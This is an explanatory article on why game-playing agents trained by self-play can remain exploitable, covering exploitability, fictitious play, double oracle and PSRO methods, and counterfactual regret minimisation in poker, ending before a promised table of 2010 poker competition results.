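# Why game-playing agents that beat their opponents can still lose to unseen strategies

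## What exploitation means and why a winning record does not rule it out

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go, poker or StarCraft II. The strongest agents learn mostly by playing many games, usually against copies of themselves, and shifting towards the choices that won. Agents trained this way have beaten top professionals at Go and poker. Some of them also lose repeatedly to opponents who play badly by any ordinary standard. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that lost to human amateurs but won over 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

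Game theorists call an agent with such a weakness exploitable, and they measure how exploitable it is. The measure requires a few definitions.

### The terms

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses. A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule for choosing a move in every situation that can arise. A deterministic policy always makes the same move in a given situation. Other policies assign probabilities to several moves and choose one randomly according to those probabilities. A mixture is a probability distribution over whole policies. The player draws one policy before each game and follows it until the game ends.

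Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary optimisation problem. The policy that scores highest against a given policy or mixture is the best response to it. A best response need not be good in any other way. For example, every policy is a best response to a chess player who resigns on the first move.

Suppose a player must commit to a policy, and the opponent, who knows it, plays a best response. The cautious choice is the policy with the highest worst-case average score. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in finite two-player zero-sum games, this score equals the lowest average score the opponent can hold the player to by committing first. It is called the value of the game. Rock-paper-scissors has value zero because both players have the same options.

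A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium policies are exactly those that guarantee a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A player who follows one does not lose on average, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on the better side. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, describes this as playing "perfect defence".

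Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that. Write v for the value of the game and u(π, σ) for the average score of policy π against policy σ. Then

exploitability of π = v − min u(π, σ),

where the minimum runs over every policy σ open to the opponent. The minimum occurs when σ is a best response, so the formula gives what a best response wins from π, on average, above the value of the game. It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for any other.

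*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses this form. Other papers score a pair of policies, one for each seat, and average the best-response winnings over the two seats. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, this average can be calculated without knowing either player's value, because one is minus the other and they cancel. Still other papers, including *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), use "exploitability" for the sum without halving it. Published figures for the same policies can therefore differ by a factor of two.

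### A biased player of rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A hypothetical policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. It has met two opponents so far, one who always plays rock and one who always plays scissors. The table gives the policy's score for each move it might make.

| Opponent | Rock (50%) | Paper (30%) | Scissors (20%) | Average per game |
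|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Always scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Always paper | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.3 |

Against always-rock, the policy wins the 30% of games in which it plays paper and loses the 20% in which it plays scissors, an average gain of 0.1 a game. Against always-scissors, it wins 50% and loses 30%, a gain of 0.2. It therefore beats every opponent it has played, on average. The last row shows always-paper, which it has not played. Against that opponent, the policy wins 20% of games and loses 50%, a loss of 0.3 a game.

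No opponent can take more from the policy than always-paper does. If an opponent randomises among the three moves, the policy's average score is a weighted average of the three rows, which cannot be lower than the lowest row. Always-paper is therefore the best response, the policy's worst average score is −0.3, and its exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. A million more games against the first two opponents would give very precise estimates of the gains of 0.1 and 0.2 but no information about the third row.

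The only equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time. It averages 0 against every opponent, so in a tournament against only always-rock and always-scissors it finishes below the biased policy. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note in their paper on the poker program Pluribus that equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors prevents a player from winning on average as well as from losing. In more complicated games, opponents make outright mistakes, and an equilibrium policy gains from them without being designed to exploit them.

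More training against the same two opponents would make the agent more exploitable. The best response to an even mixture of always-rock and always-scissors is to play rock every time, which ties with one, beats the other and gains an average of 0.5 a game. This policy's exploitability is 1, the highest the game allows. An agent that moved to it from the 50/30/20 policy would appear to improve, because its average winnings in training would rise from 0.15 to 0.5. Brown and Sandholm state more generally that, except in certain restricted ways, a player who leaves equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable too, because the opponent can change policy at any moment.

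### Average case and worst case

A win rate is an average over the opponents a policy has faced. Exploitability depends on the single worst opponent, even if the policy has never faced it, so a policy can have a good average for a long time despite a terrible worst case. Suppose the biased policy enters an open tournament in which some players always choose paper and the rest divide evenly between rock and scissors. It wins more than it loses overall as long as the paper players make up less than a third of the field.

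Ratings have the same problem. The Elo system, which chess federations use, turns match results into one number per player, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. As Timbers and colleagues observe, match results give only a relative ranking, and the order can change with the population of players in the pool. A single number per player also cannot represent a non-transitive group, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Later work splits a game into a transitive part, which ratings reflect, and a cyclic part, which they do not.

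Even a very strong opponent can leave much of an agent's weakness unexposed, as Timbers and colleagues found in an experiment on Leduc poker, a miniature two-player poker game. They trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method (one that adjusts a policy by trial and reward) and played it against a policy very close to equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 a game. An exact best response would have won about 2.39 a game from it, slightly more than from a player choosing moves at random. The near-equilibrium opponent won only 30% of that amount because, like an equilibrium player that ties with always-rock, it does not adjust its play to exploit weaknesses.

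Researchers who can compute exploitability therefore tend to prefer it to results against fixed opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these opponents can reward "brittle agents", which profit from one opponent's quirks while remaining open to attack themselves. But finding an exact best response requires going through the whole game tree, meaning every possible sequence of moves, and Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in Go at about 10^170. In a game of that size, researchers can only train an opponent against the agent and measure how much it wins. Any win reveals a real weakness, but the result is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might succeed where this one failed.

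The other defect of a worst-case measure is that it is coarse. A strong chess program with one hidden losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. The first program is still much better at chess, so a worst-case measure can supplement the average result but not replace it. Timbers and colleagues suggest also asking how much training an opponent needs before it finds the losing line, which seems the more informative question for chess and Go.

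### How the agents learn and look ahead

Go has too many positions for a program to store a separate move for each one. Modern agents instead use a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. In KataGo and similar programs, the network also estimates the chance of winning from that position. Training adjusts the weights using the positions that occur in training games. For all other positions, the network's output is an extrapolation, which may be good or bad.

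The learner gets its training games from self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. In a symmetric game, one network can play both sides. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) explains that the opponent then becomes part of the learner's environment, so single-agent methods apply unchanged. Self-play provides unlimited games against an opponent that is always about as strong as the learner.

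Before each move, the agent uses tree search to explore possible continuations one position at a time. It uses the network's move probabilities to decide which branches to explore and the network's winning estimates to judge the positions it reaches. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of positions examined. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, trains its network to imitate the moves chosen by the search and to predict who won the game. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

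Whether self-play reaches an equilibrium depends on the game and the algorithm. Murphy writes that it provably does in zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players see everything, but that it can cycle in games such as poker. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that mostly plays rock learns paper to beat itself, then scissors, then rock again. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, are more optimistic and hold that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. They are referring to principled algorithms, such as the one behind Pluribus, for which the guarantee in two-player games applies to the average of all the policies played during training, not to the latest one. Their claim also assumes sufficient compute and memory, and no agent for a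 game as large as Go has come close to having enough.

### Predictable play and unlearned positions

A policy can be exploitable for two quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, good play has to be random. Any deterministic policy for rock-paper-scissors loses every game to somebody who knows it. A poker player who bets only on strong hands wins little with them, because observant opponents fold. In such games, how often a policy makes each move matters, so a policy whose moves are all sensible can still be exploitable because it makes some of them too often.

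Looking ahead does not prevent this, and the usual form of search can cause it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. Suppose the first player searches one move ahead, assuming that the second player will reply with the equilibrium policy of playing each move a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an average value of 0, so the program may play rock every time. But those values are correct only while the second player keeps to the equilibrium. Once that player switches to paper, rock is worth −1. Ordinary search treats the value of a position as a fixed number, but in a game with hidden moves it depends on how often the searcher goes there.

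In Go and chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board and move in turn, and every position has some move that is at least as good as any other. An optimal policy can therefore be deterministic, and even an opponent who knew it in advance could not win more than the value of the game. A Go program that loses to a weak player with both colours must have misevaluated a position it reached. The underlying cause is something the network failed to learn, though predictability still matters because a deterministic program will repeat the error for anyone who can steer the game back to that position.

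Self-play is likely to leave such gaps in positions that arise only after strange or bad moves, because two copies of a strong program rarely play those moves in training. Timbers and colleagues trained a replica of AlphaZero whose network, without any search, won every game against two older Go programs. They then trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent did not pass until the board was almost full, after which both sides passed and the scoring gave the opponent the win. The replica had predicted its own victory almost to the end. The researchers' best guess is that boards of this kind had appeared only at the very start of self-play, and that later training erased what the network had learned from them. Adding search helped less than one would hope, because the network gave passing such a low probability that the search barely examined it until late in the game, and then overrated it.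 The exploit depends on computer scoring rules, since human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to the replica.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also suspect that self-play makes programs vulnerable. They suggest that a program that plays only an opponent identical to itself in strength and reasoning may explore less and learn a way of judging positions that works for those it meets but fails badly on others. This remains a conjecture because they reached it by ruling out another possible cause, the type of network.

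The two causes can occur together. A neural network that plays a large poker game has to get its probabilities right, including in situations it has rarely seen.

### Where the guarantee stops

An equilibrium policy is guaranteed not to lose on average in two-player zero-sum games. Two teams can count as two players if teammates share all their information, and Bakhtin and colleagues classify the video game Dota 2 this way. The guarantee does not hold when there are three or more separate players, or when players have interests in common.

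A game may have many equilibria, which is a problem when players choose theirs separately. Brown and Sandholm describe the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each player computes one separately and takes a position from it, the players will almost certainly not be evenly spaced. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

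Even if all players agreed on one equilibrium, that would not be enough, because the definition of equilibrium covers only players who deviate alone. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows this with a three-player game. Player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. At one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other. If only player 1 switches to attacking player 0, player 1 gains from player 0 but loses the same amount to player 2, whose attack is now unopposed, so player 1 has no reason to switch. If players 1 and 2 both switch at once, neither is worse off, and player 0 loses twice that amount despite playing an equilibrium policy throughout.

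Agents can fail in a simpler way when players share interests. Suppose two players each choose a or b, and each gets 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. An agent that learns to choose a by playing with a copy of itself gets a perfect score in training, and so does one that learns to choose b, but the two score zero when paired. Something similar happens in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier self-play agent, DORA, reached superhuman level in a two-player version without any human data, but played poorly in the full game with agents other than copies of itself.

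An agent can still win without the guarantee. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker, although its method has no known guarantee in that game. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, found that an exact equilibrium policy defeated a variety of realistic opponents in a three-player game. MacQueen and Wright offer a partial explanation. They prove that self-play produces policies with limited losses against new opponents if the game is close to a collection of separate two-player contests and an equilibrium of the whole game is also nearly an equilibrium of each contest. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that self-play settles in a part of the game where both conditions roughly hold.

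## 1951 to 2017: training against mixtures of earlier opponents

An agent that learns only to beat its latest version can keep repeating the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version is an exact best response to the one before, the versions play rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, so the training record looks like steady progress. But version 1,000 plays the same move as version 1, and every version has an exploitability of 1.

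The usual way to break such cycles is to keep the earlier opponents and train against a mixture of them. Mathematicians have proved that several such methods reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, though under conditions that are hard to meet in a large game.

### Fictitious play

George Brown described the first of these methods, fictitious play, in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. He meant it as a computer algorithm for solving two-player zero-sum games. Two imaginary players play the same game over and over. Before each round, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response to it. If n(j) is the number of times the opponent has played move j, and u(i, j) is the score of move i against move j, the player chooses the i that maximises

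Σ n(j) · u(i, j), summed over all moves j.

In each round, each player chooses the move that would have earned the most against all of the opponent's earlier moves. The algorithm outputs each player's average play over all rounds, not the latest move.

In Brown's version, the players took turns updating their counts, as Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. In nearly all later work, they update simultaneously. The main theorem, which Julia Robinson proved in 1951, is that average play converges to equilibrium under either rule in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

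In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock and stay with their current move whenever two moves look equally good. They play rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. The moves keep cycling, but each run is only three rounds longer than the last, so it makes up a shrinking share of the history, and the frequencies approach a third each. A best response wins 0.5 points a game against the average policy after 4 rounds, 0.3 after 10, 0.16 after 31 and less than 0.007 after 14,851.

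Training only against the latest version and averaging the results does not always produce an equilibrium strategy. It does in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the average plays each move a third of the time, but only because the game is symmetrical. If a win with rock were worth 2 points instead of 1, training would still cycle through the three moves equally often, but the equilibrium would be rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. A player who always chose rock would win a third of a point per game against the cycle's average. Fictitious play reaches the equilibrium in this game too, because each response takes the whole history into account.

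Robinson's theorem does not extend to all games. According to Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the question was open until 1964, when Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges. The winner gets 1 point and the loser loses nothing, so the game is not zero-sum. If one player wins the first round, the players then cycle through the moves in runs that grow by a roughly constant factor. The latest run therefore always makes up a large share of the history, and the averages never settle. Fictitious play does converge in some games that are not zero-sum, such as potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever any one player makes a profitable change. However, convergence there can take exponentially long, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

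Fictitious play can converge slowly even in zero-sum games. Robinson's argument implies that after t rounds of a game with m moves for one player and n for the other, exploitability is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten moves each, halving that bound takes 2^18 (about 262,000) times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was always t^(−1/2), so halving exploitability would take only four times as many rounds, as in the rock-paper-scissors example above.

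The conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted it for the case in which an adversary chooses between tied moves. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten moves per player that has no ties after the first round and still converges only at a rate of t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player and a rate of t^(−1/k). At k = 8, the game has 76 moves per player, and halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program. However, the researchers designed these games to converge slowly,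 and Karlin's rate does hold for some natural families, including generalised rock-paper-scissors under suitable starting conditions.

### Fictitious play with neural networks

In a large poker game, nobody can compute an exact best response or store an average over millions of past policies in a table. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, used neural networks to approximate both and called the method neural fictitious self-play.

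Each agent has two networks. The first learns an approximate best response to its opponents by trial and reward, using a memory of recent games. The second learns to imitate the first network's moves, using a separate memory that samples them evenly from all of training so far. It therefore approximates the average of all the agent's past best responses. The agent plays this average policy in 90% of games and the best response in the other 10%, because the second network would otherwise have no new behaviour to copy.

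In Leduc poker, the miniature game from the earlier experiment on near-equilibrium opponents, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06. Exact fictitious play typically needs about 1,000 passes through the whole game to do as well. Training diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced the even sampling with a window of the agent's recent behaviour.

Heinrich and Silver also tested whether averaging alone would be enough. They trained agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method, while a second network recorded each agent's average play without influencing it. The DQN agents' latest policies were highly exploitable, as expected of deterministic poker players, but so was the recorded average. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to the agents always training against each other's current policy, which showed them only a narrow and fast-changing set of situations. Playing against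 the average gave each learner a steadier opponent.

Heinrich and Silver then trained an agent for two-player Limit Texas Hold'em poker and matched it against the top three programs from a 2014 competition. It lost to all three, by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. In the same units, a player who always folds loses 750, and experts typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. The agent was therefore competitive, but win rates against three fixed opponents are little evidence of how it would do against the strategy that best exploits it. The version they entered always made the average network's most probable move. In training, that version had lost about 20 thousandths per hand to one of the three programs, while the average policy itself had lost about 50, but the convergence theory applies only to the average policy.

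### The double oracle algorithm

Fictitious play gives every past response equal weight, including the poor ones from the start of training. The double oracle algorithm instead calculates the best mixture of the policies found so far. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the algorithm for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent hides sensors to watch it.

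If the robot knew where the sensors were, or even the probability of each placement, finding the least visible route would be an ordinary path-planning problem with fast solutions. But an opponent who knew the route would move the sensors, so both sides have to randomise. With 100 possible locations and two sensors, the opponent alone has 4,950 options, and the robot has a vast number of routes. McMahan and colleagues avoided listing them all by starting with a few options for each side and adding others only when they proved useful. The algorithm works as follows:

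1. Solve the restricted game, in which each player may use only the policies in its own population, for an equilibrium mixture.
2. For each player, find a best response to the other's mixture among all the policies in the full game. The procedure that finds it is the "oracle", and there is one for each side.
3. Add the two best responses to the populations and return to step 1. Stop when neither is new.

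When the algorithm stops, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. No player can gain by switching to another policy in the populations, because the mixtures are an equilibrium of the restricted game, and no policy outside the populations does better against the mixtures than those inside. The algorithm must eventually stop, because each step before the last adds at least one policy and a finite game has only finitely many.

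If both players begin with rock alone, rock-paper-scissors takes three steps:

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper (new) |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors (new) |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | 0 | Nothing new |

With rock and paper available, the restricted equilibrium is to play paper every time, because paper beats rock and ties with itself. The first two steps are therefore the same as in training against the latest version. The methods differ at the third step, because the double oracle algorithm still has rock and paper in its population and can mix them with scissors. Stopping the algorithm one step earlier would leave a policy of always playing paper, which is as exploitable as the starting policy.

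The algorithm needs exact best responses. If its search for a reply to always-paper returned paper instead of scissors, it would find nothing new and stop at an exploitability of 1. It also needs enough steps, in the worst case as many as there are policies. Rock-paper-scissors is such a case because its only equilibrium uses all three moves.

The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of situations in which a player must choose. With two options in each of 100 situations, there are 2^100 policies. The double oracle algorithm often finishes long before it has listed them all. However, *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the algorithm needs exponentially many steps in some games. For games in tree form, such as poker, the proof assumes that ties between equally good choices are broken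 unfavorably for the algorithm. For a broader class, in which players act repeatedly in a changing world that they only partly observe, the result holds however ties are broken.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the double oracle algorithm to games in which policies are neural networks. Their method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, works as follows:

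1. Start each player's population with one policy that moves at random.
2. Play every pairing of policies in the populations many times and enter the average scores in a payoff table.
3. Solve the table for a mixture over each population.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Draw a fresh opponent from the other player's mixture before every training game.
5. Add the new policies to the populations, play the missing pairings to complete the table, and return to step 3.

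The opponents in step 4 stay fixed while the new policy trains, so any single-agent learning method will work. The method treats each whole policy as a single move, so a table for two populations of 20 policies has only 400 entries, even if the game is enormous.

Step 3 does not specify which mixture to use. Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are special cases of PSRO with different choices of mixture.

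| What the new policy trains against | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The policy currently in training | Self-play |
| The most recent stored policy | Iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
| All stored policies with equal probability | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium mixture of the payoff table | Double oracle |

They were not satisfied with any of these. Equal weights don't reflect how good the stored policies are. An equilibrium mixture may give most of them no weight, and then the new policy never learns to handle the situations they lead to. As a compromise, they gave every stored policy at least a small probability. Later researchers proposed many other ways to choose the opponents.

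The guarantee is weaker than for the double oracle algorithm, because training produces only an approximate best response and the table contains only estimated scores. According to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the equilibrium version of PSRO converges in a finite game given enough iterations, as long as training always has some chance of finding a profitable reply when one exists. Nobody can check this condition directly for a game the size of Go or StarCraft II. When training fails to find a winning reply to the current mixture, there may be no such reply, or the learner may have missed it. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a mixture that its makers could not find a way to beat with the resources they had.

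### Agents that overfit to their training partners

Lanctot and colleagues also measured what happens when agents learn only with each other. They used a laser-tag game in which two agents move around a grid and see only part of it. An agent scores a point each time it hits the other twice, which sends the other back to a starting position. They trained several pairs of agents separately on the same map, changing only the random seed. They then played the first agent from each pair with the second agent from every pair, for 100 episodes per combination, and compared the total points of agents that had trained together with those of agents that had not.

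When agents played laser tag with a partner from another training run, their scores fell by about a third on the smallest map and by more than two thirds on the largest. If they had learned to play laser tag in general, the change of partner should hardly have mattered.

| Map | Training | Points with own partner | Points with partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Learning together | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
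| Smallest | Against mixtures | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Largest | Learning together | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Largest | Against mixtures | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The rows for mixtures come from a parallel variant of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of levels (here ten) at the same time instead of one after another. Each level learns against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. Agents trained this way scored slightly less with their own partners but far more with partners from other runs. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

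The problem depended on the game. In a version where the agents collected apples and could not tag each other, those that had learned together lost only 0.3% with a new partner. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these agents did not need to coordinate.

These figures are evidence of overfitting but not of exploitability. The partners from other runs had not trained to beat the agents they met, the game was not zero-sum, and the score was both players' combined total.

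Lanctot and colleagues measured exploitability in Leduc poker, where they could calculate it. PSRO and its parallel variant improved faster than neural fictitious self-play at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability, meaning a better worst case. Against a set of fixed opponents, however, the PSRO agents won more. The researchers suggest that neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable because it learns more accurate probabilities for individual decisions deep in the game, while a PSRO agent picks a whole policy before the game and keeps to it. They attribute PSRO's better results against the fixed opponents to its policies having trained specifically to punish weaker opponents.

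### Why exploitability can rise between iterations

In rock-paper-scissors, the double oracle algorithm makes no progress for two steps. In other games, its strategy gets worse. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three policies, here called A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A and C tie.

Both players start with A, which has an exploitability of 1 because B beats it by 1. The algorithm then adds B. In the restricted game of A and B, the equilibrium is to play B every time, but C beats B by 2, so exploitability rises to 2. (McAleer and colleagues add the two players' figures, which gives 2 and then 4.) Exploitability falls to zero only when the algorithm adds C. The researchers extended the pattern to a game with nine policies, in which exploitability rose at every step except the last.

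This happens because the restricted game limits both sides. Its equilibrium is the best a player can do against opponents who are also confined to the population, so B looks perfect until someone discovers C. Training in a large game always stops early, so the final mixture after a week of computing may be more exploitable than the one from the first day, and the payoff table would not show this.

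McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle algorithm addresses this by restricting only one side at a time. It looks for the mixture over a player's population that does best in the worst case, when the opponent may use any policy in the full game. In the example, this mixture plays A two thirds of the time and B one third. B wins 2/3 of a point from it on average, because B beats A by 1 and ties with itself. C also wins 2/3, because it ties with A and beats B by 2. Exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3 instead of rising to 2.

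Exploitability can never rise under this rule. Adding a policy to the population gives the player more mixtures to choose from, while the opponent's options stay the same, so the player's best worst-case score cannot fall. The algorithm still reaches an equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are policies.

Finding the safest mixture, however, requires considering every reply in the full game, which is impossible when the game is large. Anytime PSRO approximates this mixture by training a single opponent network against it while adjusting the mixture in response. Whenever the opponent learns to beat some of the stored policies, the mixture shifts towards those that do better against it. At the end of the iteration, the opponent joins the population, and the process starts again. This version has no guarantee, because the opponent may not learn the replies that do best against the mixture.

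McAleer and colleagues found that Anytime PSRO usually helped. In a simple game with continuous moves, ordinary PSRO was more exploitable than a randomly initialised policy for roughly the first 5 million training games, while Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than that policy throughout and rarely got worse. Anytime PSRO also did better in Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. In both games, the researchers measured exploitability by training opponents, which gives only a lower bound. In Leduc poker with neural networks, Anytime PSRO improved more smoothly than PSRO but reached about the same level. With a simpler learning method on Leduc, both ended well short of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard algorithm for poker.

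Unlike the original, the anytime algorithm must also break ties between equally good replies in favor of one that is not yet in the population. In the three-policy example, B and C are equally good replies to the mixture of A and B. If the search returns B, which is already in the population, exploitability stays at 2/3, although C is an equilibrium policy. A neural network in training tends to find whichever winning reply is easiest to learn, which may well be one it has found before. McAleer and colleagues suggest rewarding the learner for playing differently from the existing population, an idea that other variants of PSRO have pursued since 2019.

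## 2007 to 2022: poker and the measurement of how much a strong player can lose

In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR improves each decision separately and needs no population, unlike PSRO and its relatives, which improve by adding whole policies to one. The strongest poker programs of the following decade used some version of CFR.

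Poker researchers also worked out how to measure exploitability in very large games. Some programs that did very well in tournaments could lose more to an opponent that exploited their weaknesses than they would by folding every hand.

### Regret at each decision

Regret is the difference between what a player could have won by acting differently and what it won. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every move in every situation a player can face. In poker, a situation consists of the player's own cards, the shared cards on the table and the bets so far, but not the opponent's cards, which the player cannot see.

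Two copies of the learner play each other over many rounds. In each round, for every situation I and every move a available there, the algorithm updates the total

R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + q(I) · [u(I, a) − u(I)].

Here u(I) is the player's average score from I onwards if both players follow their current policies, and u(I, a) is the same average if the player makes move a at I and then returns to its current policy. The weight q(I) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to I, assuming the player does everything it can to get there. This assumption is the "counterfactual" part, and without it a player that had stopped entering a situation would also stop learning how to play it.

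In the next round, the player chooses among the moves with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, it chooses among all the moves with equal probability.

Suppose the totals are +6 for calling, +2 for raising and −3 for folding, so the player calls 75% of the time, raises 25% and never folds. Suppose also that calling would now lose 1 chip on average, raising would win 3 and folding would lose 2. The policy's average is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0. If q(I) is 0.5, the totals change by −0.5, +1.5 and −1, to 5.5, 3.5 and −4. In the next round the player calls about 61% of the time and raises about 39%.

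The current policy may keep shifting like this indefinitely, but its average over all rounds approaches equilibrium, as in fictitious play.

A player's regret for the whole game is how much more per round it would have won with the best single fixed policy. Zinkevich and colleagues show that this regret is at most the sum of the player's positive regrets in the separate situations. The resulting bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, but grows with the number of situations. Karlin had wrongly conjectured the same 1/√T rate for fictitious play.

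Suppose each player's regret is at most ε, and player 1 wins w per round on average, so player 2 wins −w. No fixed policy would have won player 1 more than w + ε per round against the policies player 2 used. Facing those policies one after another is the same, on average, as facing their mixture, so a best response to player 2's average policy wins at most w + ε. By the same reasoning, a best response to player 1's average policy wins at most −w + ε. Averaging these two bounds cancels the w's, so exploitability averaged over the two seats is at most ε. The argument fails with three players or in a game that is not zero-sum, because the winnings no longer cancel.

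### Solving a smaller game

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 9 × 10^17 states. That was too many for CFR in 2007, so Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified version, called an abstraction. They sorted hands by their strength and their chance of improving, divided them into ten equal groups in each betting round, and had the program treat the hands in each group alike. This reduced 3.19 × 10^14 situations to 57 million.

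After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the average policy was exploitable for 2.2 milliblinds (thousandths of a big blind) a hand within the simplified game. Zinkevich and colleagues warned that this figure did not cover opponents whose strategies were not limited to the simplified game.

The equilibrium of a restricted game is safe only against opponents under the same restrictions, as in the double oracle algorithm. A program that plays every hand in a group the same way will overplay the weakest and underplay the strongest, and an opponent who can distinguish between those hands may profit.

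No-limit hold'em adds a similar problem with bets. Players can bet any number of chips they have, but the simplified game includes only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot. When an opponent bets another amount, the program substitutes the closest of these sizes. If it treats a bet of 70% of the pot as a full-pot bet, for example, it will fold as often as it would to the larger bet, although the opponent has risked less.

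### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

Finding a best response requires only one pass through the game, but in limit hold'em that pass would take ten years at three billion states a second, according to *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011). The paper's method computes an exact best response in just over a day on 72 processors.

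Their program steps through only the bets and shared cards, which a spectator could see. At each point it tracks the probability of each hand the fixed agent might hold, up to 1,326 in all, and finds the best reply for all its own possible hands together. At the showdown it sorts the hands by rank and works down the list, which is faster than comparing every pair. Treating deals that differ only by a swap of suits as the same makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work splits into 24,570 pieces that different processors can handle separately.

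Johanson and colleagues applied the method to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table shows, in milliblinds per hand, each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, and how much a best response would win against that program.

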